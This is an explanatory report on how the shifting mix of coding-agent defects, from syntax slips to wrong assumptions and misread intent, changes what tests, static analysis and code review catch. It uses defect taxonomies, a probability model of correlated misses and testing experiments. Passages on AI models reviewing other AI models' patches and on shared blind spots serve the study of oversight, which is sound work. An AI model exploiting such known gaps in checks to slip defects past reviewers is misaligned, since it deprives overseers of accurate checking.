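# How the Changing Mix of Coding Agent Errors Affects What Oversight Can Catch

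## Defects, checks and the reported change in what coding agents get wrong

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code base, edits it, runs commands and submits a change with little help from a person. Programmers call the proposed change a patch, or a pull request once the agent submits it for review. Agents' patches, like people's, contain defects, which are flaws that make the code do something other than what its owners wanted. Software teams look for defects by running tests, using static analysis tools (programs that inspect code without executing it) and having a person or another AI model review the patch. Each of these checks catches some kinds of defect better than others, so how many defects a team can expect to catch depends partly on which kinds the agent introduces.

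Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, reported in *LLM Coding Notes*, a post on X of January 26, 2026, that the kinds of mistakes coding agents make had changed. He said he had gone from about 80 percent manual coding in November to about 80 percent agent coding in December. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that the mistakes he saw were now "subtle conceptual errors" of the sort a hasty junior developer makes, rather than simple syntax errors, such as a missing bracket that stops a program from running. The most common mistake, in the passage that atmoio quotes in *There is no skill in AI coding*, was that models make wrong assumptions on the user's behalf and carry on without checking them.

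In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani described how this can happen over a longer job. The model misunderstands something early and builds an entire feature on that misunderstanding, and the user notices only several pull requests later. Karpathy later gave an example from his own app, MenuGen, where an agent made a senseless assumption about reusing emails. According to Audience Intelligence's *The Productivity Tip*, he said the result would have been "really catastrophic" if he had not caught it.

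All this is one experienced user's impression, and Osmani's account starts from Karpathy's post, so it is hardly independent confirmation. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from a laboratory at Columbia University, includes mismatched business logic and poor error handling, but it covers tools only as of November 2025, so it cannot show a change. Karpathy gave no counts, and without them a change in the defect mix (the share of all defects in each class) is easy to misread. Suppose an agent used to leave 60 syntax errors and 40 wrong assumptions in every hundred patches, and now leaves 5 syntax errors and 40 wrong assumptions. Wrong assumptions have risen from 40 to 89 percent of its defects without becoming more frequent. Agents also run their own code and can repair what crashes before anyone sees the patch, so a user may stop seeing syntax errors that the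 model still makes.

### One request, four faulty patches

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to "let users export their orders". The owner wants a button on the customer's account page that downloads a spreadsheet of that customer's past orders. The shop's database stores prices in cents, so 1999 means $19.99. The request doesn't include any of these details.

A surface error is a defect that a machine can recognise without knowing the task. For example, a patch might call a function, `write_spreadsheet`, that exists neither in the code base nor in any library it uses. Bad syntax and type clashes, such as adding a number to a piece of text, are also surface errors.

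Another patch runs, but takes its column headings from the customer's first order, so the page crashes for a customer with no orders. This is a missing case, meaning code that is right for some inputs or places but absent or wrong for others that also needed it. In a larger code base, an agent may miss places, for example by changing how prices appear on one page and leaving the old format on three others.

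An agent makes a wrong assumption when it fills a gap in the request or its context with a false belief it hasn't checked. For example, it might assume the stored prices are in dollars when they are in cents and copy them unchanged into the spreadsheet, so that a $19.99 book appears to cost $1,999. It could have avoided the mistake by reading the code that prints invoices.

Misread intent means code that does something other than what the request asked for. An agent might take "users" to mean the shop's staff, who also use the software, and build a working administrator's page that downloads every customer's orders in one file. One could also call this a wrong assumption about the word "users", and the two classes are close. The difference is that the export with wrong prices is still an attempt at the right feature, while this page is a different feature.

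Researchers also divide defects into omissions, where code the task needed is missing, and commissions, where the code is written wrongly. The crash for customers without orders is an omission, and the call to a nonexistent function is a commission. The staff page is both, because the patch adds a feature the owner did not want and lacks the one the owner wanted. Omissions are hard to spot when reading a patch because there is no faulty line to see.

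### What each check compares the code with

Every check needs an oracle, which is a source for what the correct behaviour is. A test's oracle is an expected result that its author wrote in advance. The test runs the code on an input the author chose and compares the output with that result. Any test that reaches the call to `write_spreadsheet` fails at once, but the crash for customers without orders shows up only if someone thought to test such a customer.

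Whether a test catches the price error depends on who wrote it. If the owner wrote it and expects to see 19.99 in the file, the test will fail. If the agent wrote it together with the patch, the expected value probably comes from the same belief about dollars, and the test will pass. Similarly, the staff page passes every test that logs in as an administrator and downloads a file. Only a test that looks for a button on the customer's page will fail.

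*Introduction To Software Testing*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian college KEC, distinguishes functional tests, which compare outputs with specified behaviour, from structural tests, which people design by looking at the implementation. Functional tests could in principle find every bug but would take infinite time, while structural tests are finite and cannot find every error. In the export, for example, one test customer with three orders is enough to run every line of the patch, but this leaves the empty case untested.

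A static analysis tool uses a different oracle, a catalogue of rules about code in general. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) used two common tools, Pylint for Python and PMD for Java. Each tool parses a program into a syntax tree, a structured map of its grammar, and matches rules against that tree. After excluding rules about style and some others, they used 350 of Pylint's rules and 226 of PMD's. A typical rule flags code that uses a variable before giving it a value.

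Such a tool can flag the nonexistent function without any rules specific to shops. It may also catch some omissions that recur across programs. Pylint, for example, has a rule for network requests without a time limit. The tool has no rule that customers may have no orders, although a strict one might warn about taking the first item of a list that could be empty. It would not flag 1999, which is a valid number, or the staff page. But if the shop's programmers had defined separate types for cents and dollars, mixing them up would be a type clash, which a tool could detect. So whether a mistake about prices counts as a surface error depends partly on how much the team has written down in a form that tools can use.

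A reviewer reads the patch, usually with the request at hand, and uses their own understanding of the task and the code base as the oracle. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) describes reviews at one company that made engineering software. One to four colleagues, mostly from the programmer's own team, read the new and modified code before meeting to discuss it. A single task could run from 100 to 5,000 lines. A colleague who knows that the shop stores prices in cents would probably question the price column, while a newcomer would have no reason to. The owner would recognise the staff page as the wrong feature within seconds, but a reviewer who sees only the changed lines would see a tidy administrator's page. An AI reviewer works from the patch and whatever else the team supplies, and it too needs information about what the owner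 wanted.

A check's detection rate for a class of defects is the share of those defects that it finds. An escape is a defect that remains after all the checks have run.

Agents can also write patches faster than people can review them. Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI work that is too large or too hard for people to check directly. In a simple example, one AI model reviews another's patches, and a person checks the ones it flags.

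### How researchers classify defects

Surface error, missing case, wrong assumption and misread intent are convenient classes for talking about agents, but most studies sort defects by older schemes. The most influential is Orthogonal Defect Classification, or ODC, which Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, developed at IBM. The programmer who corrects a defect picks one of eight types according to the correction:

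- *Function*: a significant capability or interface is at fault, and the fix should require a formal design change.
- *Assignment*: a few lines are at fault, such as those that set initial values.
- *Interface*: the code interacts wrongly with other components, for instance through a bad call.
- *Checking*: the code fails to validate data before using it.
- *Algorithm*: a task is incorrect or inefficient, and reimplementing it locally fixes the problem.
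- *Timing/serialization*: the code mismanages shared or real-time resources.
- *Build/package/merge*: the mistake lies in version control or in assembling the product.
- *Documentation*: publications or maintenance notes are wrong.

The programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect, which is close to omission and commission.

Chillarege and colleagues argued that the distribution of defect types reflects the process that produced the code. Function defects, for example, should become rarer as a product moves from design to final testing. In one pilot, a component's function defects instead grew to almost half of the total by the last period, roughly the system test phase. That pointed to reviewing the design again rather than testing more intensively. The researchers already knew that the component had been in trouble, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the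 method than as proof that it works.

A second IBM example concerned defects that corrupted memory in the MVS operating system. Boundary conditions were the main trigger, and timing was the trigger in only 12.4 percent of cases, although engineers commonly believed that timing was to blame. Inspecting code for boundary conditions was therefore a better use of effort than testing on varied hardware, which would have been the obvious remedy for timing defects. Knowing the kind of defect changed the choice of check, and the same reasoning would apply to a change in what agents get wrong.

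It is less clear how far the signature idea carries over. Wagner, in *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* (2008), reports the software-quality author Stephen Kan's objection that the link between defect types and project phases is still an open question, and that the distribution of types also depends on a company's processes and maturity. The idea is also harder to apply to AI-written code, which a model often produces as an isolated snippet outside any sequence of phases. Cotroneo and colleagues therefore kept ODC's defect types and dropped its record of what triggered each defect.

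In 1990 Boris Beizer published a much more detailed scheme, later amended by Otto Vinter, that gives each kind of bug a four-digit code. Codes beginning with 1 cover faults in the requirements, and codes beginning with 2 cover sound requirements that the programmer implemented wrongly. This distinction matters for agents because people often give them very short requests. The crash is an incomplete requirement (131x) if the owner should have mentioned customers without orders, but a missing case (231x) if the agent should have thought of them.

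Some of Beizer and Vinter's distinctions depend on the programmer's state of mind. A wrong variable name is a typing slip if the programmer mistyped it, and a data bug if the programmer believed the name was right. For an agent's patch, a classifier has to infer this from the code and any log the agent left. Vallespir, Grazioli and Herbert, in *A Framework to Evaluate Defect Taxonomies*, compared six schemes and found that Beizer's categories overlap, so people can classify the same defect in different ways, whereas ODC's types are mutually exclusive.

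Mäntylä and Lassenius's scheme classifies the defects that code reviewers find. Functional defects may cause a failure when the code runs, and fall into seven groups: resource, check, interface, logic, timing, support and "larger" defects, which are missing or wrong functionality that can't be traced to a few lines. Evolvability defects make code more error-prone or harder to understand or change. In nine industrial and 23 student reviews, about 75 percent of the findings were evolvability defects. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same 75:25 ratio among more than 1,400 changes in two open-source projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found roughly the reverse for CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, with 75.9 percent of its reviews concerning functional aspects.

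These ratios reflect what the reviewers looked for and what earlier checks had already removed, as well as the mix of defects in the code itself. The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study tested their code before review, whereas studies of reviews of uncompiled code found many syntax errors. Mäntylä and Lassenius left syntax errors out of their classification scheme, reasoning that the compiler finds them best.

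Applied to the shop's four patches, the schemes might give these labels:

| Faulty patch | Chillarege and colleagues | Beizer and Vinter | Mäntylä and Lassenius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a function that does not exist | Interface, incorrect | Typographical (511x) or construct misunderstood (512x) | Interface |
| Crashes for customers without orders | Checking, missing | Missing case (231x) or incomplete requirement (131x) | Check |
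| Shows cents as dollars | Assignment or algorithm | Scaling, units (4216) | Resource or logic |
| Builds a staff page | Function, incorrect | Feature misunderstood (211x) or ambiguous requirement (114x) | Larger defect, or outside the scheme if the request was at fault |

The row on prices shows why Karpathy's observation is hard to test with ODC. "Wrong assumption" names a cause, but ODC classifies defects by how they were corrected, because Chillarege and colleagues reasoned that asking programmers where a problem came from would collect opinions rather than measurements. Classifying by correction makes ODC easier to apply consistently, but it puts an agent's unchecked belief about prices in the same class as an ordinary slip in a line of code. Other established schemes do little better. Vallespir and colleagues compared six schemes and found that none records the human error behind a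 defect.

Recent studies of AI-written code have the same problem. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), like Cotroneo and colleagues, translates static analysis warnings into ODC types, which allows comparison across languages but cannot count wrong assumptions. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, uses Beizer's broad categories, and its "Requirements, Features and Functionality" category could include both the crash for customers without orders and the staff page. Other researchers have created new classes for misinterpretations and missing corner cases. These come closer to what Karpathy described, but according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, many such schemes are specific to one study, benchmark or language, which makes it hard to compare their figures from year to year.

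## A probability model of how the mix of defects decides what escapes

Even if everyone sorted defects into the same classes, the number that escape would depend not only on how many are in each class but also on how often each check misses each class and whether the checks tend to miss the same defects. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives a probability model that relates these quantities.

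Littlewood and colleagues adapted a 1985 model of program failures by Eckhardt and Lee, who considered separate teams writing the same program. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the programs would tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams never communicated, because some inputs are harder to handle. Flight control software, for example, is more likely to go wrong during a landing in turbulent wind than in level flight on a calm day, whoever wrote it. Littlewood and colleagues applied the same reasoning to checks, because some defects are harder to find than others.

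### Miss rates for one check and for two

The model uses a numbered list of every defect a program could contain, where p∗(i) is the chance that a randomly chosen defect is defect i. These chances depend on who wrote the program. If an agent stops making syntax errors, p∗ falls for each of those errors and rises for its other defects.

Let θA(i) be the chance that check A misses defect i when it is present. If A is a review by one member of a team, θA(i) is the share of the team's reviewers who would miss that defect. If A is a set of randomly chosen tests, it is the share of such sets that would fail to expose it. The overall miss rate of A is the average of θA, weighted by how common each defect is:

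E[θA] = Σ p∗(i) θA(i)

Multiplying this by the expected number of defects in the program gives the number that A is expected to leave behind. A check's miss rate therefore depends on the mix of defects in the code it examines. The same test suite can have a low miss rate for an author who makes typing slips and a high one for an author who misreads requests.

Now add a second check, B. Suppose that for any particular defect, whether A misses it has no effect on whether B does. Both then miss defect i with probability θA(i)θB(i), and the average over all defects is

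E[θAθB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If the two checks missed defects independently, the expected share of defects that escape both would be the product of their miss rates. The covariance corrects for some defects being harder to catch than others. It is positive if A and B tend to miss the same defects, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

It follows that repeating one check does worse than independence predicts. Putting A in place of B gives

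E[θA²] = (E[θA])² + Var(θA) ≥ (E[θA])²

because a variance is never negative. The two sides are equal only if A is equally likely to miss every defect. Intuitively, if one reviewer has missed a defect, it is probably a hard one, so a second reviewer is more likely than usual to miss it as well.

This matters most when people stack many safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows why stacking is attractive, using techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If ten of them failed independently, the probability that all ten failed together would be one in ten billion. But if all ten always missed a kind of case that came up one time in a hundred, that probability would be at least one in a hundred, a hundred million times higher. Adding more techniques with the same weakness would not bring it below one in a hundred.

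Two different checks do better than independence predicts only when the covariance is negative, but even when it is positive, they can do better than repeating one check. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. So if two rounds of A would leave as many defects as two rounds of B, one round of each leaves fewer, unless both checks miss every defect at the same rate. If A is much better than B, though, repeating A may be best.

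Among programs written by AI, the covariance appears to be positive. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 people had separately written the same missile-launch program. Coding agents produced 48 versions that passed an entry test, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of these failures arose where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

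Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary inputs. So checking an agent's program by comparing its outputs with those of a second model's version may be least reliable for missing cases.

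### Railway signalling data

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it. Each student examined two simulated programs, each containing eight seeded defects, planted to measure how many a check finds. The defects came from real signalling contractors. After exclusions, the data covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

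Some defects were hard for one group and easy for the other. In the second program, 94 percent of testers missed one defect that only 15 percent of code checkers missed, while 81 percent of code checkers missed another that only 28 percent of testers missed. From these individual miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs of people would miss:

| Share of defects missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
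|---|---|---|
| One code checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Two code checkers do worse than the 17 percent (41.2 percent of 41.2 percent) that independence predicts. One of each is the best pair for both programs, although the covariance is slightly positive for the first and negative for the second. With only eight defects per program, that difference in sign could easily be due to chance. The students worked separately, so the figures for pairs depend on the model's assumption that neither person's result would affect the other's.

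The researchers then asked what would happen if the mix of defects changed. Four of the 16 defects involved train subroutes, which are labels for the permitted paths over sections of track. Code checkers missed 70.4 percent of these and 33.3 percent of the others, while testers missed 29.2 percent of the subroute defects and 54.6 percent of the others. With this mix, code checking was the better single check, missing 42.6 percent of all defects against 48.3 percent for testing. In a hypothetical program where half the defects involved subroutes, testing would be the better check even if everyone's skill stayed the same, because testers would miss 41.9 percent of all defects and code checkers 51.9 percent.

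Under the new weights, a mixed pair with one person from each group still does better than two testers. When the weights are applied to the 16 individual defects, the mixed pair misses about 19.5 percent and two testers miss about 23.4 percent. Littlewood and colleagues calculated 19.4 percent for the mixed pair and 19.2 percent for two testers, slightly favoring two testers, because they treated all defects in a class as equally hard. That assumption makes repeating a check look better than it is. It barely changed the mixed pair's figure because, within each class, the two groups' misses were almost unrelated.

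### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent's patches contain 100 defects in a month, and the team runs tests and then reviews every patch. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Class | Defects | Tests miss | Review misses | Expected escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 60 | 5% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Missing cases | 30 | 50% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Misread intent | 10 | 90% | 80% | 7.2 |
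| All | 100 | 27% | 41% | 15.6 |

If tests and review missed defects independently, 27 percent of 41 percent of the defects would escape, or 11.1 percent. The actual figure is 15.6 percent because both are good at finding surface errors and bad at finding misread intent.

The order of the checks affects how good each one looks. Reviewers would miss 41 percent of the original hundred defects. After testing, they miss 15.6 of the remaining 27, or 58 percent, because the tests have already removed most of the easy ones. A manager who measured only the review stage might wrongly think the reviewers were careless.

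Suppose a newer agent makes 6 surface errors instead of 60, and nothing else changes. Then 14.8 of the 46 defects escape. The number that escape has fallen slightly, but the share has doubled from 16 to 32 percent. Tests now miss 53 percent of all defects, up from 27 percent, and review misses 54 percent, up from 41 percent, although neither check has become worse at finding any given kind of defect.

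The agent's improvement also did little for the finished product. It removed 54 defects but prevented only 0.8 escapes, because tests and review together were already catching 98.5 percent of surface errors. The team benefits mainly from having fewer surface errors to fix.

The share of hard defects can therefore rise without more defects escaping. The number of escapes rises if the agent introduces more hard defects or if the checks get worse at finding them. An agent can introduce more hard defects by writing more code. If the newer agent wrote twice as many patches with the same defects per patch, 29.6 defects would escape each month, nearly twice as many as with the older agent. Writing about 6 percent more patches would be enough to cancel the improvement.

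### The counts a team would need

To predict how many defects escape, a team would need to know how many defects of each class the agent introduces per patch, how many patches it submits, and what share of each class each check misses. It would also need some evidence on whether the checks tend to miss the same defects within a class. For example, if tests and review each fail to catch half of the missing-case defects, 25 percent of those defects escape if the misses are independent, but 50 percent escape if both checks miss the same ones.

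An older model called COQUALMO, short for Constructive Quality Model, uses counts of this kind. According to *Prioritization of Software Process Improvements*, by Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, it divides defects into requirements, design and coding defects. For each class, it estimates how many defects are introduced, multiplies that number by the shares that automated analysis, peer review and testing each leave behind, and adjusts the result using historical data. The removal rates came from a two-round survey of experts rather than from counts of defects. Beckhaus and colleagues add that industrial studies usually consider only one class, mostly coding defects, to limit the work of collecting data. Studies that cover only coding defects leave out requirements defects, the class closest to misread intent.

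Wagner's *Software Quality Economics for Combining Defect-Detection Techniques* extended Littlewood's model to include costs, but it also lacked measured rates. Wagner wrote that the method needed typical miss rates for each technique and that nobody had yet applied it to real-world data.

These numbers are hard to get because a team can't directly count the defects that nobody has found. A team can measure miss rates by seeding defects, but not how many defects the agent introduces on its own. User reports reveal some escapes, though often late, and a user who doesn't know what the program should do may never notice that it is wrong. If reviewers find fewer defects over time, the agent may be making fewer or the reviewers may be missing more.

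### Weighting defects by how often they cause failures

So far each defect has counted equally, but some cause far more failures than others. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites an extreme case from Edward Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems, in which a third of the defects found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A check that found all of these defects and no others would have a detection rate of one third but would hardly improve reliability.

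Littlewood, Popov and colleagues therefore added a second set of weights to their model, where q∗(i) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure comes from defect i. The average of θA with these weights is the share of the program's failure rate that remains after check A, assuming that programmers fix everything the check finds. The earlier results still hold with q∗ in place of p∗. Repeating a check does worse than independence predicts, and two different checks do better than it predicts if their covariance is negative.

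The two weightings can favour different checks. Tests that sample real use at random are more likely to find defects that cause failures often, so they may greatly reduce the failure rate while finding few defects. A reviewer may notice a defect that would affect one customer in a million as readily as one that would affect everybody.

In the invented example, suppose each surface error causes a failure in one of every 1,000 uses, each missing case in one of every 10,000, and each instance of misread intent in one of every 100. The program then fails 163 times in 1,000 uses before any checks and about 74 times after tests and review. Tests and review leave only 16 percent of the defects but 45 percent of the failures, nearly all of them from misread intent. Cutting surface errors from 60 to 6 lowers the failures after tests and review only from about 74 to about 73.

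Frequency still doesn't fully measure harm, because a rare failure may do a lot of damage. For the online shop, one download that reveals every customer's orders to a stranger could do more harm than hundreds of crashes. Wagner's extension accounts for this by estimating a cost for each severity class.

### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that, for each defect, one check's result does not influence the other's. This is reasonable for a type checker and a reviewer who never sees its output, but less so when a reviewer reads an AI's comments before looking at the code. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) examines the same problem in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on X-rays and a human reader makes the decision. Ideally, readers should examine the X-rays before seeing the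 software's marks, but the researchers could not assume that they did.

They therefore assigned the human reader two miss rates for each class of case, one for cancers the software had marked and one for cancers it had missed. In their example, which used invented but realistic values, the reader missed 40 percent of difficult cancers that the software had marked and 90 percent of those it had not. They warned that such a gap does not prove the software influenced the reader, because the "difficult" class could include some cases that are easy for both and others that are hard for both.

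*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives more direct evidence that an AI review influences the human reviewer. In its study of 29 developers, those who started from a ChatGPT review mostly looked at the places it flagged, and they found no more high-severity issues than those who worked without it. A defect that the AI missed may therefore become harder for the person to find.

Passing tests could have a similar effect by reassuring reviewers. If review in the original invented example caught 40 percent instead of 50 percent of the missing cases that got past the tests, escapes would rise from 15.6 to 17.1.

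The model also treats miss rates as fixed, but reviewers' behaviour depends on what they expect. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5 percent) adjusted what they looked for when code was labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logical errors and to focus on readability and coding conventions, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors.

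Such changes could easily outweigh the small gain from the newer agent in the example. If reviewers came to trust the newer agent and missed 90 percent of misread intent instead of 80 percent, 15.7 defects would escape, slightly more than before the agent improved. If they instead used the time saved on surface errors to look for missing cases, and missed 40 percent of them instead of 50 percent, escapes would fall to 13.3.

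When agents run the team's tests before submitting a patch, the defects those tests can find are mostly gone by the time the team runs them again, so the second run finds almost nothing. In the model, running identical tests twice counts as one check, and repeating a check means making a fresh attempt, such as choosing new random tests or asking another reviewer.

Finally, the author and the checker may be the same AI model or closely related ones. The checker may then often miss the defects that the author often makes, so that p∗ is high where θ is high. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites evidence that errors are correlated across AI models and proposes measuring this dependence by dividing the checker's miss rate on the author's own defects by its miss rate on defects seeded independently of the author. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that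 the two tend to fail together.

The seeded defects need to have the same mix of classes as the author's defects, or the ratio will be misleading. In the invented example, review misses 41 percent of the older agent's defects and 54 percent of the newer agent's. If someone tested the newer agent's reviewers with seeded defects in the older agent's proportions, the ratio would be 1.3, which would look like a shared blind spot even though only the mix differs. Calculating the ratio separately for each class, as Ghanem suggests when comparing AI checkers with other kinds of tools, would avoid this error.

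## Experiments with human testers and code readers

Most measured detection rates come from experiments in which people look for known defects in programs that other people wrote. Many later experiments build on the one in Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), though later authors usually cite the 1987 journal version. Basili and Selby recruited 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland in 1982 and 1983, and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation in 1984. The professionals had ten years' experience on average.

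The participants looked for 34 defects in four programs of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of routines for handling lists and a database of references. Some defects were the original programmers' own mistakes, and the researchers seeded others. Each person used three techniques, each on a different program:

- *Code reading*: the participant works out from the source code what each small part does, combines these parts into a description of the whole program, and compares it with the specification.
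- *Functional testing*: the participant sees the specification but not the code, divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and tests each group and its boundaries.
- *Structural testing*: the participant writes tests from the code until they have run every statement, and only then sees the specification, to judge whether the outputs are right.

The professionals found an average of 5.1 defects per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. In the first student group, reading and functional testing did about equally well and structural testing did worse. In the second, which had only 13 students, no technique was reliably better than another. For all 74 participants together, the average detection rates were:

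| Class (number of defects) | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (10) | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Commission (24) | 54% | 54% | 44% |
| Initialization (2) | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Computation (8) | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control (7) | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Interface (13) | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| All (34) | 54% | 55% | 41% |

The first two rows cover all the defects, and the next four rows group most of them by type. Four defects are not in those groups. Three were mistakes in using data structures, and each technique found less than 30 percent of them. The fourth was a misspelled error message, which about one in six code readers noticed.

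Three differences were statistically significant: structural testing found fewer omissions than either of the other techniques, functional testing found the most control defects (those that send the program down the wrong path), and code reading found the most interface defects. Individual participants found anywhere from none to all of a program's defects.

Interface defects are the closest match in this experiment to wrong assumptions. Basili and Selby use the term for code that relies on something outside its own module, for example by assuming that another routine has already filled an array with blanks. Six of the 13 interface defects were in the list program and seem to share one cause. The routine that creates a list sets its end marker to 0, but several other routines assume that an empty list has a marker of 1, so they treat a list with one item as empty. A reader can compare the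 two conventions in the code, and understanding one of these defects makes the other five easier to find. The advantage of reading may not extend to assumptions about things outside the code, such as what a shop owner means by "users".

The experiment gives no detection rate for misread intent. Every participant had a detailed specification, and Basili and Selby left out defects in the requirements.

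### Why tests based on code can miss absent code

Of the people who used structural testing, 44 percent found no omissions in the program they tested. The plotting program, for example, never drew points below the horizontal axis because the code for them was missing, although its specification allowed negative coordinates. As with the empty order list in the shop's export, a tester can run every statement without trying the missing case, because points on or above the axis run all the code that draws points.

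If the specification had asked only for points on or above the axis, the program would have been right to ignore the others, but the rule would have required the same tests. The rule depends only on the existing code, so it cannot require tests for missing code. A structural tester may still happen to choose a point below the axis and notice that it doesn't appear, which is presumably how these testers found 39 percent of the omissions.

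A stricter rule, branch testing, requires tests to exercise both outcomes of every condition in the code. This can expose a missing case when the programmer wrote the condition but handled only one outcome, such as code that gives members a discount but doesn't specify what happens for everyone else. It doesn't help if the programmer never wrote the condition. Functional testing doesn't have this limitation as long as the specification mentions the case. The plotting specification mentions negative numbers, so a functional tester has a reason to try one.

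An agent that writes tests from its own patch has the same problem. Writing them from the request instead helps only if the request is detailed, and the functional testers in the experiment had a much better way to judge whether output was correct than many users give an agent.

The professionals' tests ran 97 percent of the statements on average. Basili and Selby also found no correlation between this coverage and the number of defects people found.

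Testers also overlooked failures that were visible in the output. Among the 61 participants whose test inputs the researchers analysed, the tests exposed 68 percent of the defects, and participants reported 70 percent of those. So of every 100 defects, the tests failed to expose about 32, and participants overlooked about 20 more.

### Confidence and the promise of later tests

The professionals guessed that they had found 75 percent of the defects, but they had found only 50 percent. Code readers' guesses had a correlation of 0.79 with their real performance, while functional testers' guesses had no correlation with theirs. Even so, *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) reports that more than 90 percent of the participants thought functional testing had worked best.

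After the experiment, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made code reading part of its normal process. To Basili's surprise, this seemed to have very little effect on defects. This may have been because people read less carefully, expecting testing to make up for their mistakes. In a follow-up experiment, developers who could not test their code read it more effectively than those who knew they could test it later.

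This is evidence that the prospect of testing can weaken review, an effect that the probability model leaves out. The laboratory then tried a process called Cleanroom, in which developers must read their code and are not allowed to test it themselves. In the first project, the failure rate during testing fell by 25 percent. But Cleanroom also changed other things, and developers spent about half of their coding time reading instead of the usual tenth, so the drop can't be attributed to the ban on testing alone.

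### Replications with students

Later experiments disagree on which technique is best. *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques*, by Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues, compares several of them. In 1995 Kamsties and Lott tested 50 students and concluded that the three techniques could be equally effective if inexperienced people had enough time. In 2001 Juristo and Vegas found in the second of two experiments, with 46 students, that code reading did worse than both kinds of testing for every type of defect.

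*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012), by Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, reports the largest set of replications. They ran the same experiment eight times at four universities, with 455 students in all. The students examined three C programs of 146 to 209 lines, each with seven defects. On average, functional testing exposed 79 percent of the defects, branch testing exposed 78 percent, and code readers reported 47 percent. Code reading came last in all six replications that included it.

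Juristo and colleagues taught their students the same step-by-step method that Basili and Selby's readers used, so a difference in method doesn't explain why reading did badly in their study. Basili and Selby had given that explanation for poor reading results in earlier studies.

Much of the gap comes from the scoring. Juristo and colleagues credited testers for writing a test that would expose a defect, whether or not they noticed the failure, while code readers had to report the defect. If their testers had noticed only 70 percent of exposed failures, as Basili and Selby's did, functional testing would have scored about 56 percent instead of 79, and its lead over reading would have fallen from 32 percentage points to about 9. This adjustment is rough because the two studies used different people and programs.

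Juristo and colleagues also included no interface defects, the type on which Basili and Selby's readers had the clearest advantage. Juristo's participants were all students, and in Basili and Selby's experiment reading did better than testing only among the professionals.

In both experiments, functional testers had no special difficulty with omissions. The results differ for structural testing, which in the replications was generally as good as functional testing for every type of defect. The stricter branch rule may explain part of the difference. Tests that cover every branch of a 200-line program may also include so many ordinary inputs that they hit a good number of missing cases by accident.

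Code readers tended to notice a missing initialization more often than a wrong one, but a missing condition less often than a wrong one, so omissions were not consistently easier or harder to find. How often readers noticed the same type of defect also varied from program to program, and Juristo and colleagues could find no pattern. They concluded that the classification, which they had taken from Basili and Selby, did not separate hard defects from easy ones.

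If two missing conditions can differ as much in how easy they are to find as a missing condition and a wrong calculation, it is hard to predict from the defect mix how many defects will escape detection. Knowing that an agent now misses more cases, for example, doesn't help much in predicting how many of them a reviewer will catch. A useful classification would need to group defects by what someone must know or do to find them.

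### Defects that survived until late

In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) studied defects that had escaped detection rather than planted ones. He read the 100 most recent defect reports from each of two military aircraft software projects. The operational software had about half a million instructions in one project and about 100,000 in the other. Both were already in use, so nearly all of these defects had got past the earlier checks.

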